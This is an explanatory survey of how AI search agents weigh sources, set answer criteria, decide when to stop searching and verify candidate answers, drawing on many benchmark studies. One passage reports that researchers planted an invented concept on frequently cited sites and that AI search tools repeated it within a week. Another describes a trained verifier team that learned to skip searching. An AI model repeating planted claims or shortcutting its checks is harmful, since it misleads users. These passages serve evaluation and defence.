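The second step is worth including because dead links are common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs* (2026) found that 16.2% of the web addresses cited by two deep research agents, which write long reports with citations, didn't work, compared with 6.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Some addresses had never existed, but most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once worked, so an archive might still hold a copy of the page.

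An official report can disappear in the same way. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report, at a government domain that had been shut down months earlier. The source was excellent, but readers could no longer open it there. A copy of the same report would be a better replacement than a news article about it.

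### Why two copies count as one source

Agreement between two sources is useful when they could have made different mistakes. Suppose each of two sources has a 5% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%, and the chance that both give the same wrong figure is lower still. If the second source copied the first, the chance that both are wrong is still 5%. Ten more copies wouldn't change it.

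The two editions of the UN Statistical Yearbook therefore count as one source. Their agreement shows that the agent probably didn't misread the figure and that the UN hadn't revised it between the editions, but not that the UN calculated it correctly. Similarly, an agent can use a college guide that takes its tuition figure from Virginia Tech in place of the missing PDF, but not as independent confirmation of it.

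Copies are often hard to recognize, as when several newspapers print the same news-agency report. A toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union lists misattributing secondary or syndicated material as a separate type of error in AI answers. Identical wording, the same unusual rounding or a shared mistake suggests a common origin. The agent can follow each page's references back until they reach a shared source or end, and then count the origins instead of the pages.

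Language models are bad at choosing between sources by default. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations, each attributed to an invented source. Most of the models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the table with a social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 models favored that version over the government's, even though both copies named the same user.

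When two users supported a claim in a single table, the models mostly kept to the government's version, so repeated text influenced them more than the number of supporters did. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and chose between fixed answers without reasoning first, so a current search agent may do better. Even so, merging duplicate pages before the model weighs them is safer than relying on an instruction.

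Repetition also makes false claims easy to plant. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. An invented concept is especially easy to plant because no earlier page contradicts it.

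### Answering from memory

An agent may also use no source at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how many BrowseComp questions models can answer without tools. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5%, but a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, which rewards guessing. GPT-5, with one attempt, scored 8% in Lin and colleagues' test. Models can answer questions from other benchmarks this way too. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave the exact answer to 36.7% of 3,869 questions from search benchmarks without searching.

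Models with tools also rely on memory to decide what to search for. In *LiveBrowseComp*, each model built more than half of its queries around information that first appeared in its own reasoning, not in retrieved results. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Starting from a guess can be efficient. A model that remembers the name of a likely referee can search for that name instead of for "Brazilian referee". But it may then look only for evidence that confirms its guess. Xiao and Yu tested this by suggesting a wrong answer to the agents before they searched. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and its searches returned evidence for the right answer much less often. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about as accurate as they were without the suggestion.

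*LiveBrowseComp* also removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Six models had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools, but they solved only 6.2% when searching the reduced collection, again with four attempts. The paper concludes that fruitless searching led the models away from correct answers they already knew. But the score would also drop if a model found no support and declined to answer, which is the right behavior for a lookup.

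To test how well models search when they can't rely on memory, the same researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the answers to the new questions probably aren't much harder to find. The gap in the models' scores shows how much a BrowseComp score can depend on what a model already knows. GPT-5.4 did best, though newer models may well score higher.

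A remembered answer is useful as a candidate to check. The plan should require a document that supports it and include at least one search that omits it from the query, so that other candidates can appear.

### What audits of citations found

Audits of real products show which sources the products cite and whether those sources support the answers. In one of the largest audits, Seo and colleagues asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They collected the cited pages and had a language model assess 761,495 citations.

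Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the citations and company pages 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of the citations to be the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. For 30.6% of the citations, the answer misrepresented the source or made a claim that wasn't in it.

The models that chose better sources weren't the most accurate at reporting them. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable types of source, but 42.3% failed the accuracy check. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

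Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability between models, which suggests that the search system matters more than the model. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 3,996 pages cited or returned by 12 systems and found something similar. A DeepSeek model with a good search tool but no step-by-step reasoning outperformed a reasoning version with a worse tool. One of the researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool ranked third.

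A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

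Some of that decline may come from the scoring. When a citation ended a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, which penalizes long reports with few citations. Seo and colleagues found a weaker, opposite trend, in which answers with more citations had fewer misrepresented sources.

Other audits used different questions and standards, so their error rates aren't comparable.

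- *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.
- In EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%. The full BBC/EBU report gives a rate of 72% for Google's Gemini and under 25% for each of the other three assistants.
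- Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources.

Most of these audits cover advice, news or long reports rather than single facts. They also examine only the citations a product displays, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions that displayed citations aren't a complete record of the pages a system retrieved. An agent may have read the primary source but cited a blog, or cited the primary source after reading only its snippet.

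## How does an agent decide beforehand what counts as an answer?

A figure from a good source can still fail to answer the question, as with the 208 branches of UniCredit's Romanian subsidiary. An agent is more likely to notice this if it writes down its success criteria before it sees any candidate answers. Once it has a plausible number, it can easily reinterpret the question to fit it.

### Writing the specification

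"Which Nordic capitals have more than 700,000 inhabitants?" sounds precise, but it leaves several things open. A full specification might be:

| Line | Specification |
|---|---|
| Kind of answer | A list of cities, chosen from Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo, Reykjavik and Stockholm |
| Unit | Registered residents |
| Date | The turn of the year 2025–26, for all five cities |
| Definition | Everyone registered within the municipal boundary |
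| Evidence | A figure from each country's statistical office, with the exact table row |
| Completeness | A recorded figure for all five cities, including those that fall short |
| "Not found" | No usable figure for a city after trying the fallbacks; report that city as undetermined |

The answer depends most on whether the agent counts residents of the municipality or of the built-up area. At the end of 2024, the municipalities of Copenhagen and Helsinki each had a little under 700,000 residents, so only Oslo and Stockholm qualified. The built-up areas around Copenhagen and Helsinki each have more than a million people, so four of the five capitals qualify by that definition. If the agent can't tell which definition the user intends, it should give both lists.

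The date matters because Helsinki, which had about 684,000 residents at the end of 2024, has been growing by roughly 10,000 a year. But a date criterion can be too strict. Sweden and Finland publish their counts for December 31, while Denmark, Norway and Iceland use January 1. An agent that accepted only December 31 counts would reject three good figures over a one-day difference.

The last line prevents a misleading omission. If the agent finds no figure for Helsinki and leaves it off the list, the reader will assume that Helsinki has fewer than 700,000 people.

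Some questions state most of their criteria. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. It specifies World Bank data from 2023 and excludes countries without immunization data for that year. Most users don't specify this much, so the agent has to supply the missing criteria. Verification systems such as FineVerify can later check a candidate answer against these criteria.

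Completeness is harder to specify for an open list, such as every film shot in a certain town. *Modelling Stopping Criteria for Search Results using Poisson Processes* (2019), a study of document screening, sets a target short of finding every item. A search is acceptable if it finds at least a share R of the relevant items, and a stopping method is reliable if at least a share p of its searches are acceptable. With R = 0.9 and p = 0.95, at least 19 in 20 searches must find at least 90% of the relevant items.

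An agent can't measure that share during a live search but can estimate it from the overlap between two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 20 films, another finds 15, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The agent has found 23 different films, so about two are probably missing. The true total is likely to be higher, because both searches tend to find the well-known films and miss the obscure ones.

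### When "not found" is correct

An agent can sometimes establish that a question has no single answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) divides unanswerable questions into three categories. The last column of the table below adds the evidence that would justify not answering.

| Problem | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | The tournament's date |
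| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | A source saying that tigers give birth to live cubs |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | Two readings, a country and a US state, with different capitals |

A failed search is weaker evidence, because the answer may exist somewhere the agent didn't look. The agent can still report how the search failed. In *PassiveQA* (2026), the model distinguishes between a topic that is missing from the collection and one that is covered without the required fact. For CITIC, that is the difference between finding no annual report and finding one without a branch count. The second result rules out at least one obvious source.

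*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that searches in a loop until it either has enough evidence to answer or judges that more searching is unlikely to help, in which case it reports failure.

### ResearchSpec

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a report-writing system from the Chinese company Meituan. The system writes its requirements in a document called a ResearchSpec before the main research begins.

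1. Three planners search briefly and independently, and each drafts a specification.
2. A judge merges the drafts.
3. A critic looks for missing questions and cases, and a reviser adds them.
4. Software checks that every section has a unique number and all the required fields.
5. Researchers work on the sections in parallel. Each receives the whole ResearchSpec and one section to write.

For each section, the ResearchSpec gives the scope, the questions to answer, some possible sources, and the people, studies or cases to include. It doesn't change once the researchers have started.

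The Meituan team compared four versions of the specification on the same tasks. A language model measured how many of the test's hidden criteria each plan covered, and another graded the finished reports.

| Specification | Criteria covered by the plan | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 53.8% | 81.7 |
| Three planners, merged | 60.5% | 85.1 |
| Merged and revised once | 63.1% | 84.3 |
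| Merged and revised twice | 62.5% | 84.9 |

Merging three plans raised the report score by 3.5 points. Revising the merged plan raised its coverage but not the report score. After one revision, the reports met more of the explicit requirements (91.6%, up from 89.1%) but fewer of the implicit ones (82.8%, down from 87.1%). A second revision raised the implicit score to 88.0%. The total scores of the three merged versions differ by less than a point, which could be noise, since the graders sometimes judge unchanged text differently.

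Revision may not help if the critic misses that the plan is too narrow. In one case, the task was to review research on generative AI and the labor market. The critic flagged that the plan lacked a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the reviser added it, and the study's main result reached the final report. But the revised plan still lacked two other required studies, on scientific writing and on answers to patients' questions, and so did the report, which scored 11.43 out of 100.

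These results come from report-writing tasks, where a specification is mostly a list of topics to cover. A lookup question already sets many of the conditions, so extra planners have less to add, but they could still expose an ambiguity. If one planner takes "Copenhagen" to mean the municipality and another takes it to mean the built-up area, the agent has to deliberately choose between them when it merges the plans.

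### Criteria that change during the search

*DuMate-DeepResearch* (2026), a report-writing system from Baidu, uses criteria to decide when to stop as well as what to look for. In round t, its criteria are

ρₜ = (ρᵖ, ρᵉₜ)

The persistent criteria ρᵖ come from the topic and the report's outline, and stay fixed. The system rewrites the ephemeral criteria ρᵉₜ after every round, based on the evidence so far. These criteria list sections with missing or shallow information and conflicts between sources. The system marks further searching as unnecessary and stops when no gap remains, or stops after 15 rounds.

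In the bank comparison, a persistent criterion might be that both branch counts refer to the same year-end. After the first round, an ephemeral criterion might be to find a newer annual report for CITIC, because its count is from 2011.

The Baidu team tested the system without its criteria, averaging three runs. The full system scored 58.03% on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. Removing the criteria only from the writing stage lowered the score to 57.61%, and removing them from planning and research too lowered it to 57.53%. The criteria therefore added just 0.08 points through better searching. Such a small gain is weak evidence against using them in lookups, because one outdated figure barely affects the grade of a long report but can make the answer to a lookup wrong.

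*Don't Stop Early* (2026) reports a larger benefit from setting criteria for what counts as enough information at each step of a research plan. It attributes most of the improvement in its tests to these criteria and to tighter control over what information the steps share. The tests involved written reports, including documents for sales staff.

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that judges whether it has enough information to answer short factual questions, so their results apply more directly to lookups. A verifier agent reads the question, the past queries and their results, and looks for queries that were repetitive, vague or off-target. If it then decides that the information is insufficient, a search agent writes another query. Otherwise, an answer agent responds. The system has at most four turns.

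The team of three separately trained 7-billion-parameter models averaged 43.8% across seven question sets, compared with 42.1% for a single agent. With 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were 36.9% and 32.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the team was also trained differently from the single agent.

A sufficiency judge can fail by approving questions without any retrieved evidence. This happened when Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter team with a standard method. The team learned never to call the search agent, and its average score fell to 28.0%.

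Even a well-trained verifier has a vague task here, because its prompt doesn't define "sufficient". It could easily approve a comparison of CITIC's 2011 branch count with an undated count for UniCredit. A written specification would let it check the date, definition and source separately and report which one failed.

### When is one more search worth it?

A stopping rule also has to consider cost. After k failed searches, another is worthwhile if

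q(k) × V > c

where q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the search. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses this comparison for an agent that can also ask a person. A successful search then saves the cost of the person's answer and the expected wait for it. In the worked example, an agent that has already asked keeps searching while it waits, until five searches have failed.

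Suppose that a search costs 5 cents, which is about what GPT-5.5 spent per search with Question's Gambit, and that a correct answer is worth $1. There is an 80% chance that the answer can be found at all. If it can, each search has a 40% chance of finding it. Then

q(k) = 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.6ᵏ) / (0.8 × 0.6ᵏ + 0.2)

| Failed searches | Chance that the answer can be found | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected gain |
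|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 32% | 32 cents |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 24 cents |
| 4 | 34% | 14% | 14 cents |
| 6 | 16% | 6.3% | 6.3 cents |
| 7 | 10% | 4.0% | 4.0 cents |

The agent should stop after seven failures, when the expected gain drops below 5 cents. If the answer were worth $10, it should stop after twelve. After seven failures, there is still a 10% chance that the answer can be found, so the agent should report "not found" rather than "doesn't exist".

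The calculation assumes each search is independent of the others. Seven rewordings of one query are much less useful than seven searches in different places. Agents also don't know these probabilities, so a plan usually needs a simpler rule, such as the limit of five failed searches in the UniCredit brief.

Once the agent has a candidate, q becomes the chance that another search would correct the answer. UniCredit's lead over CITIC was so large that a slightly different count wouldn't change the answer. But if the agent found a population of 699,000 for Helsinki, it should search again.

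### Stopping too early and too late

An agent can stop too early because one source fails. In a case from Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to contain all the airport data it needed, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent found the same data, continued with other sources, and got part of the answer.

Other agents search for longer than is useful. Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 turns. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then leveled off, while costs kept rising. They measure cost in tokens per correct response:

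(generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / correct responses

Each quantity is a total over all questions, and declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct. When o4-mini switched from low to high reasoning effort, this cost nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

In some tests, better stopping rules have saved only about one search round or less. *HALT* (2026) stops a search once the evidence passes a sufficiency check. With a small model, it cut the average number of search rounds from 5.52 to 4.56 on one question set and from 5.71 to 4.69 on another, with almost no change in accuracy. On a third set, it saved only 0.12 rounds. A fixed limit of five rounds was about as accurate on all three sets, while a limit of three lost about a point of accuracy on two of them.

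*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) suggests first checking how many searches a better stopping rule could save. Researchers can use the answer key to find the earliest point at which each run could have stopped with a correct answer. An agent can't do this in practice, but if even stopping at these points would save few searches, a better stopping rule won't help much.

### How DeepSearchQA scores lists

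For its 900 questions, DeepSearchQA measures precision, the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the agent submitted. They combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also puts each response into one of four categories. If the correct Nordic capitals are Oslo and Stockholm, the scoring works like this:

| Submitted list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Category |
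|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Stockholm | 100% | 100% | 100% | Fully correct |
| Stockholm | 100% | 50% | 67% | Partially correct |
| Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo, Stockholm | 50% | 100% | 67% | Correct with extra answers |
| Reykjavik | 0% | 0% | 0% | Fully incorrect |

The incomplete list and the padded list have the same F1, so only the category shows whether the agent missed a city or added wrong ones.

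The Gemini agent had an F1 of 81.9% but got only 66.1% of the questions fully correct. On 10.3% it found every correct item but added wrong ones, and on 10.0% it found nothing correct. The remaining 14% or so were partially correct, so incomplete lists were somewhat more common than complete lists with wrong items added. GPT-5 Pro's results were similar, with 65.2% fully correct. Both systems date from 2025.

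Written criteria might have caught some of the errors. GPT-5 Pro was asked which botanists in a library's collection had never held a certain professorship. It found the right list of botanists but didn't remove the ones who had held the post. In another case, the Gemini agent couldn't find official figures for freight transport, so it ranked countries by its own estimates. A criterion for what counts as evidence would have ruled out those estimates.

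DeepSearchQA is less useful for testing whether agents can report "not found". On single-answer questions, an agent that says no answer exists gets the same zero as one that gives a wrong answer. That is fair when every question has an answer, but an agent loses no points by guessing.

### Do agents admit that there is no answer?

Xie and colleagues tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Access to search raised nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they correctly abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones, 47.7% instead of 54.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell much less on average, and for most of them search reduced abstention only slightly.

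The models were already poor at abstaining without search, particularly when the question lacked context. With search, they abstained on only 22.0% of those questions. They did better when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer. All nine models are older, and current ones may behave differently.

The standard for abstaining was also fairly lenient. The test follows the approach of *AbstentionBench* (2025), which counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstaining, along with outright refusals. In a lookup, a caveat alone isn't enough, and the agent should tell the user which criterion it couldn't meet.

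An agent can score well on unanswerable questions by declining every question, so a good test also has to measure unnecessary refusals. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each of 194 multiple-choice questions in two versions. One includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Both offer the option to abstain, which is correct only when the right answer is missing.

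This is easier in multiple choice than in a search because the model can see every option. A similar test for search agents could remove the supporting documents from a fixed collection, as *LiveBrowseComp* did, and give credit for reporting that the answer wasn't there.

### Can early criteria lock in a mistake?

The main objection to writing criteria early is that the agent understands the question least at the start. If it misreads a condition, it may consistently reject the right answer. For example, the question whose answer is Plastic Man mentions a television show with fewer than 50 episodes. An agent that wrote "live-action show" into its criteria would reject him, because his show was animated.

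A brief search beforehand reduces this risk. LongCat's planners look at sources before they draft the ResearchSpec, and DuMate writes its outline after an exploratory round. DuMate also asks the user to clarify ambiguous requests. Neither system fully removes the risk, because LongCat fixes the whole ResearchSpec before the main research and DuMate never changes its persistent criteria.

An agent can revise its criteria when it has a good reason. DuMate's rules for changing its research plan are a useful model. The planner keeps the plan by default but can change it if a task fails, a section lacks evidence, sources conflict, an important gap appears or the user's needs change. It may not add tasks just to make the plan look more thorough.

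An agent should revise its criteria only for reasons that come from the question or from how sources define the question's terms. For example, it can relax the date criterion after learning that Nordic statistical offices use dates one day apart, but it shouldn't drop the 50-episode limit because its favorite candidate's show had 80 episodes.

When an agent changes a criterion, it should record the old version, the new version and the evidence for the change, so that a later check can determine whether the change corrected a mistake or just made a candidate fit. It also has to reconsider the candidates it rejected under the old criterion. For example, if it changes "live-action show" to "television show", it has to go back to Plastic Man, whose show was animated.

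## How does an agent check a candidate answer?

A search usually ends with a plausible candidate, which the agent has to accept or reject. If the agent wrote success criteria before searching, it can test the candidate against each one. If it has several candidates, it can run the same tests on all of them and keep the one that does best.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

An agent has to search among thousands of fictional characters with a few vague clues to find Plastic Man, but it can check that answer by looking up his name, reading his backstory and counting the episodes of his show. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls this difference in effort the asymmetry of verification. His examples include BrowseComp questions and sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but very little time to check.

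In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) compared how many tool calls three models made to find an answer with how many they made to check one.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, finding | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
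| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 made about four times as many calls to find an answer as to check one. The gap was much smaller on GAIA, where finding an answer took fewer calls.

Having a candidate answer to check saves little work when the question asks for a single fact. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the question is how many tokens of context OpenAI's codex-1 agent supported in May 2025. A candidate answer of 192,000 hardly helps, because the agent still has to find the page that gives the limit. Likewise, the agent can confirm CITIC's branch count only by opening the report it should have used in the first place.

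Checking that a list is complete can be as hard as compiling it. An agent can quickly confirm that each film on its list was shot in a certain town, but it has to search again to learn whether any are missing. Similarly, checking one candidate doesn't show that it is the only one that fits.

### FineVerify

*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several candidates and tests them all against one list of conditions. The same model does the searching and the checking.

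1. The model splits the question into checks, each of which is one condition that the right answer must meet. BrowseComp-Plus questions yield about 13 checks on average, and questions from the other test sets yield three or four.
2. The model runs a full search and proposes a candidate.
3. For each check, the model looks for evidence about this candidate. It marks the check "supported" if the evidence confirms the condition, "contradicted" if the evidence refutes it, and "not found" if the evidence doesn't clearly do either.
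4. The system converts the marks to numbers and averages them.
5. If every check is supported, the system stops and returns the candidate. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 for another candidate. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the candidate with the highest score.

For a question with m checks, the score of a candidate is

s = (φ(j₁) + φ(j₂) + … + φ(jₘ)) / m

where jᵢ is the mark on check i and φ(jᵢ) is the value of that mark. In the main tests, "supported" is worth 1 and the other two marks are worth 0. If a later search proposes an answer that the system has already checked, the system reuses the earlier marks.

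The model writes the list of checks once and uses it for every candidate, so the scores are comparable. But a mistake in the list affects every candidate. One question described an author who had been "nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s". Gemini 3 Flash turned this into two checks, one for a nomination and one for a nomination for a second award, which is a different condition. Such mistakes seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 60 lists by hand and found only this one.

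### Scoring what the agent couldn't find

Suppose an agent splits the Plastic Man question into five checks and has two candidates.

| Check | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes breaks the fourth wall | Supported | Supported |
| Received help from ascetics | Supported | Not found |
| Is known for humor | Supported | Supported |
| Had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s | Supported | Supported |
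| The show had fewer than 50 episodes | Contradicted | Not found |

The winner depends on the value of "not found".

| Value of "not found" | Candidate A | Candidate B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 | A |
| 0.5 (partial credit) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 | Tie |
| 1 (lenient) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1.0 | B |

Under lenient scoring, B gets a perfect score of 1.0 and the search stops, even though the agent has found no evidence for or against two of the five conditions. A character whom no page mentions would also score 1.0, because no source would contradict any of the conditions.

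In Zhao and colleagues' tests, lenient scoring lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.5% to 50.5%, only one percentage point above a single search with no checking. Partial credit did about as well as strict scoring. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a checking system with a similar rule that a check that crashes or can't run adds no positive evidence.

Strict scoring also has a weakness, because it treats a contradiction the same as missing evidence. A scores higher in the example, but if A's show really had too many episodes, A can't be the answer, while B still could be. Contradictions were rare in the marks that Zhao and colleagues reviewed by hand, making up 6 of the 143 marks for wrong candidates and none of the 123 for correct ones.

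Rejecting a candidate after one contradiction is risky, though, because the source or the question may be wrong. One BrowseComp-Plus question describes a man who left school a year after he was admitted. The system marked this detail as contradicted for the correct man because a source said he had left after less than a year. In the five-check example, the agent should recheck A's episode count and search further for B's two missing facts before choosing.

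The average also gives every check the same weight. Help from ascetics is much stronger evidence for a candidate than a sense of humor, but each adds 0.2 to the score.

### How much FineVerify helps

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 564 questions from four benchmarks: BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSearchQA, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese search questions. Every method in the table except the single search used the same four searches per question.

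| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Cost per question, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 59.2% | 71.3% | $0.11 |
| Most common answer | 60.1% | 73.1% | $0.41 |
| Answer with the highest self-reported confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% | $0.41 |
| One overall check of each candidate | 64.7% | 75.2% | $0.59 |
| Merging all candidates into a final answer | 66.3% | 76.8% | $0.48 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% | $0.45 |

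FineVerify beat a single search by 8.2 points with GPT-5-mini and 5.6 with Gemini 3 Flash, gains too large to be due to chance. It only narrowly beat merging the candidates, answering six more questions correctly with GPT-5-mini and one more with Gemini 3 Flash, at a slightly lower cost. Choosing a candidate by self-reported confidence, which needs no further searching, gave most of the improvement over a single search.

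FineVerify outperformed merging when there were more candidates. On BrowseComp-Plus, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from 60.5% with four searches to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. The score with 12 searches was higher than the larger GPT-5's score with a single search. Merging stopped improving after 12 searches.

GPT-5-mini needed more candidates because it was already choosing well among the ones it had. With four searches, it found the right answer at least once for 122 of the 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and FineVerify chose a right answer for 121 of them. For the other 78 questions there was no right answer to choose. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states the general limit. If β is the chance that all the candidates are wrong, then a method that picks one of them can be right at most

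1 − β

of the time. Here β was 39%, so no way of choosing could have scored above 61%.

Choosing was harder on the live web. On xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini had a correct candidate for 66 of the 100 questions, but FineVerify chose a correct one for only 53. In a DeepSearchQA-style question about mammography machines, the correct candidate was Finland, and one check was whether it ranked in the top ten OECD countries in 2023. The OECD's page showed 2022 figures by default, and switching to 2023 meant clicking a control that didn't change the page's address. The verifier couldn't click the control, so it marked the check "not found".

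Two details of the BrowseComp-Plus test may have favored FineVerify. The verifier could open full documents, while the searcher saw only excerpts, so some of the gain over voting and merging may come from reading more. Zhao and colleagues had also corrected errors in the questions, some of which they found with FineVerify's help. They therefore repeated the test on 150 uncorrected questions, where FineVerify scored 64.0% and a single search scored 53.3%. Giving each candidate one overall check scored 63.3%, which is one fewer correct answer than FineVerify.

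These scores are well below the 90.5% that the newer GPT-5.5 reached on BrowseComp-Plus with Question's Gambit.

### Why voting barely helps

Majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, added less than a point on average for GPT-5-mini and nothing on BrowseComp-Plus. Voting fails when a search is more likely to end at one particular wrong answer than at the right one.

Suppose each search has a 30% chance of finding the right character and a 40% chance of settling on another character who fits most of the clues. The remaining searches end at scattered wrong answers. The more searches the agent runs, the more certain it becomes that the wrong character will win the vote. But with 16 searches, the chance that at least one finds the right character is

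1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 99.7%

and a reliable checker needs only one.

Near misses like this are common. In the small sample that Zhao and colleagues examined, wrong candidates from GPT-5-mini passed 43% of their checks, and those from Gemini 3 Flash passed 81%. Zeng and colleagues found the same problem when they ran K2 on 100 BrowseComp questions, 16 times each. At least one run was right for about 34% of the questions, but the majority answer was right for only about 12%.

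Voting can work well when the wrong answers are scattered. GLM-4.5 answered 16% of the same questions correctly with one run and 35.7% with a vote among eight. Increasing the number of runs from eight to 32 raised this to 40.8% and used about 560 more tool calls per question. Checking the candidates from the first eight runs and weighting each vote by the checker's score reached 45% with about 100 more calls per question. With 100 questions, the difference between 40.8% and 45% could be chance, but the difference in tool calls is far too large for that.

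Using a checker improves little on voting when checking an answer is as hard as finding one. On xbench-DeepSearch, where Zeng and colleagues found the two about equally difficult, a checker raised GLM-4.5's score only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

### Errors in the test questions

FineVerify's marks show which condition a candidate failed, so they can help find faulty questions. Zhao and colleagues looked for reference answers that had failed a check and for questions where several candidates had passed every check. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed errors in 10 of their 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

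Four questions contained a false condition. One describes the person who wrote an article about *The Little Mermaid* as the winner of an architecture medal, but the medal went to someone else with the same name. The other six questions had more than one correct answer. For example, one asks for an esports player's previous team, but he had played for several. In three of the six, the alternatives were only different forms of the same name.

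To find questions with several correct answers, Zhao and colleagues had to turn off the rule that stops the search at the first perfect score. An agent that follows this rule returns the first answer it verifies and misses any others. When a question is supposed to have only one answer, the agent can test that assumption by searching for another.

An error rate of 5% also makes the best systems harder to compare. When two agents both score above 90%, faulty questions may account for many of the answers marked wrong.

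### Looking for weak points in the search

FineVerify works from the question and the candidate, without using the record of the search. DeepVerifier, a system introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), checks that record for the steps most likely to have gone wrong.

To learn which steps those are, they ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 90 research tasks, about half of which it failed. Two annotators compared each failed run with a human solution and listed the agent's mistakes. They found 555 in total, or about 12 per failed run, and sorted them into five classes:

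- **Finding sources.** This was the largest class. The agent relied on the wrong evidence or on searches that were too general.
- **Reasoning.** The second-largest class included premature conclusions, misread evidence and invented or overconfident claims.
- **Understanding the problem.** The agent misinterpreted what the task asked for.
- **Taking actions.** The agent made errors in carrying out its steps.
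- **Running out of steps.** The agent reached its limit before it finished.

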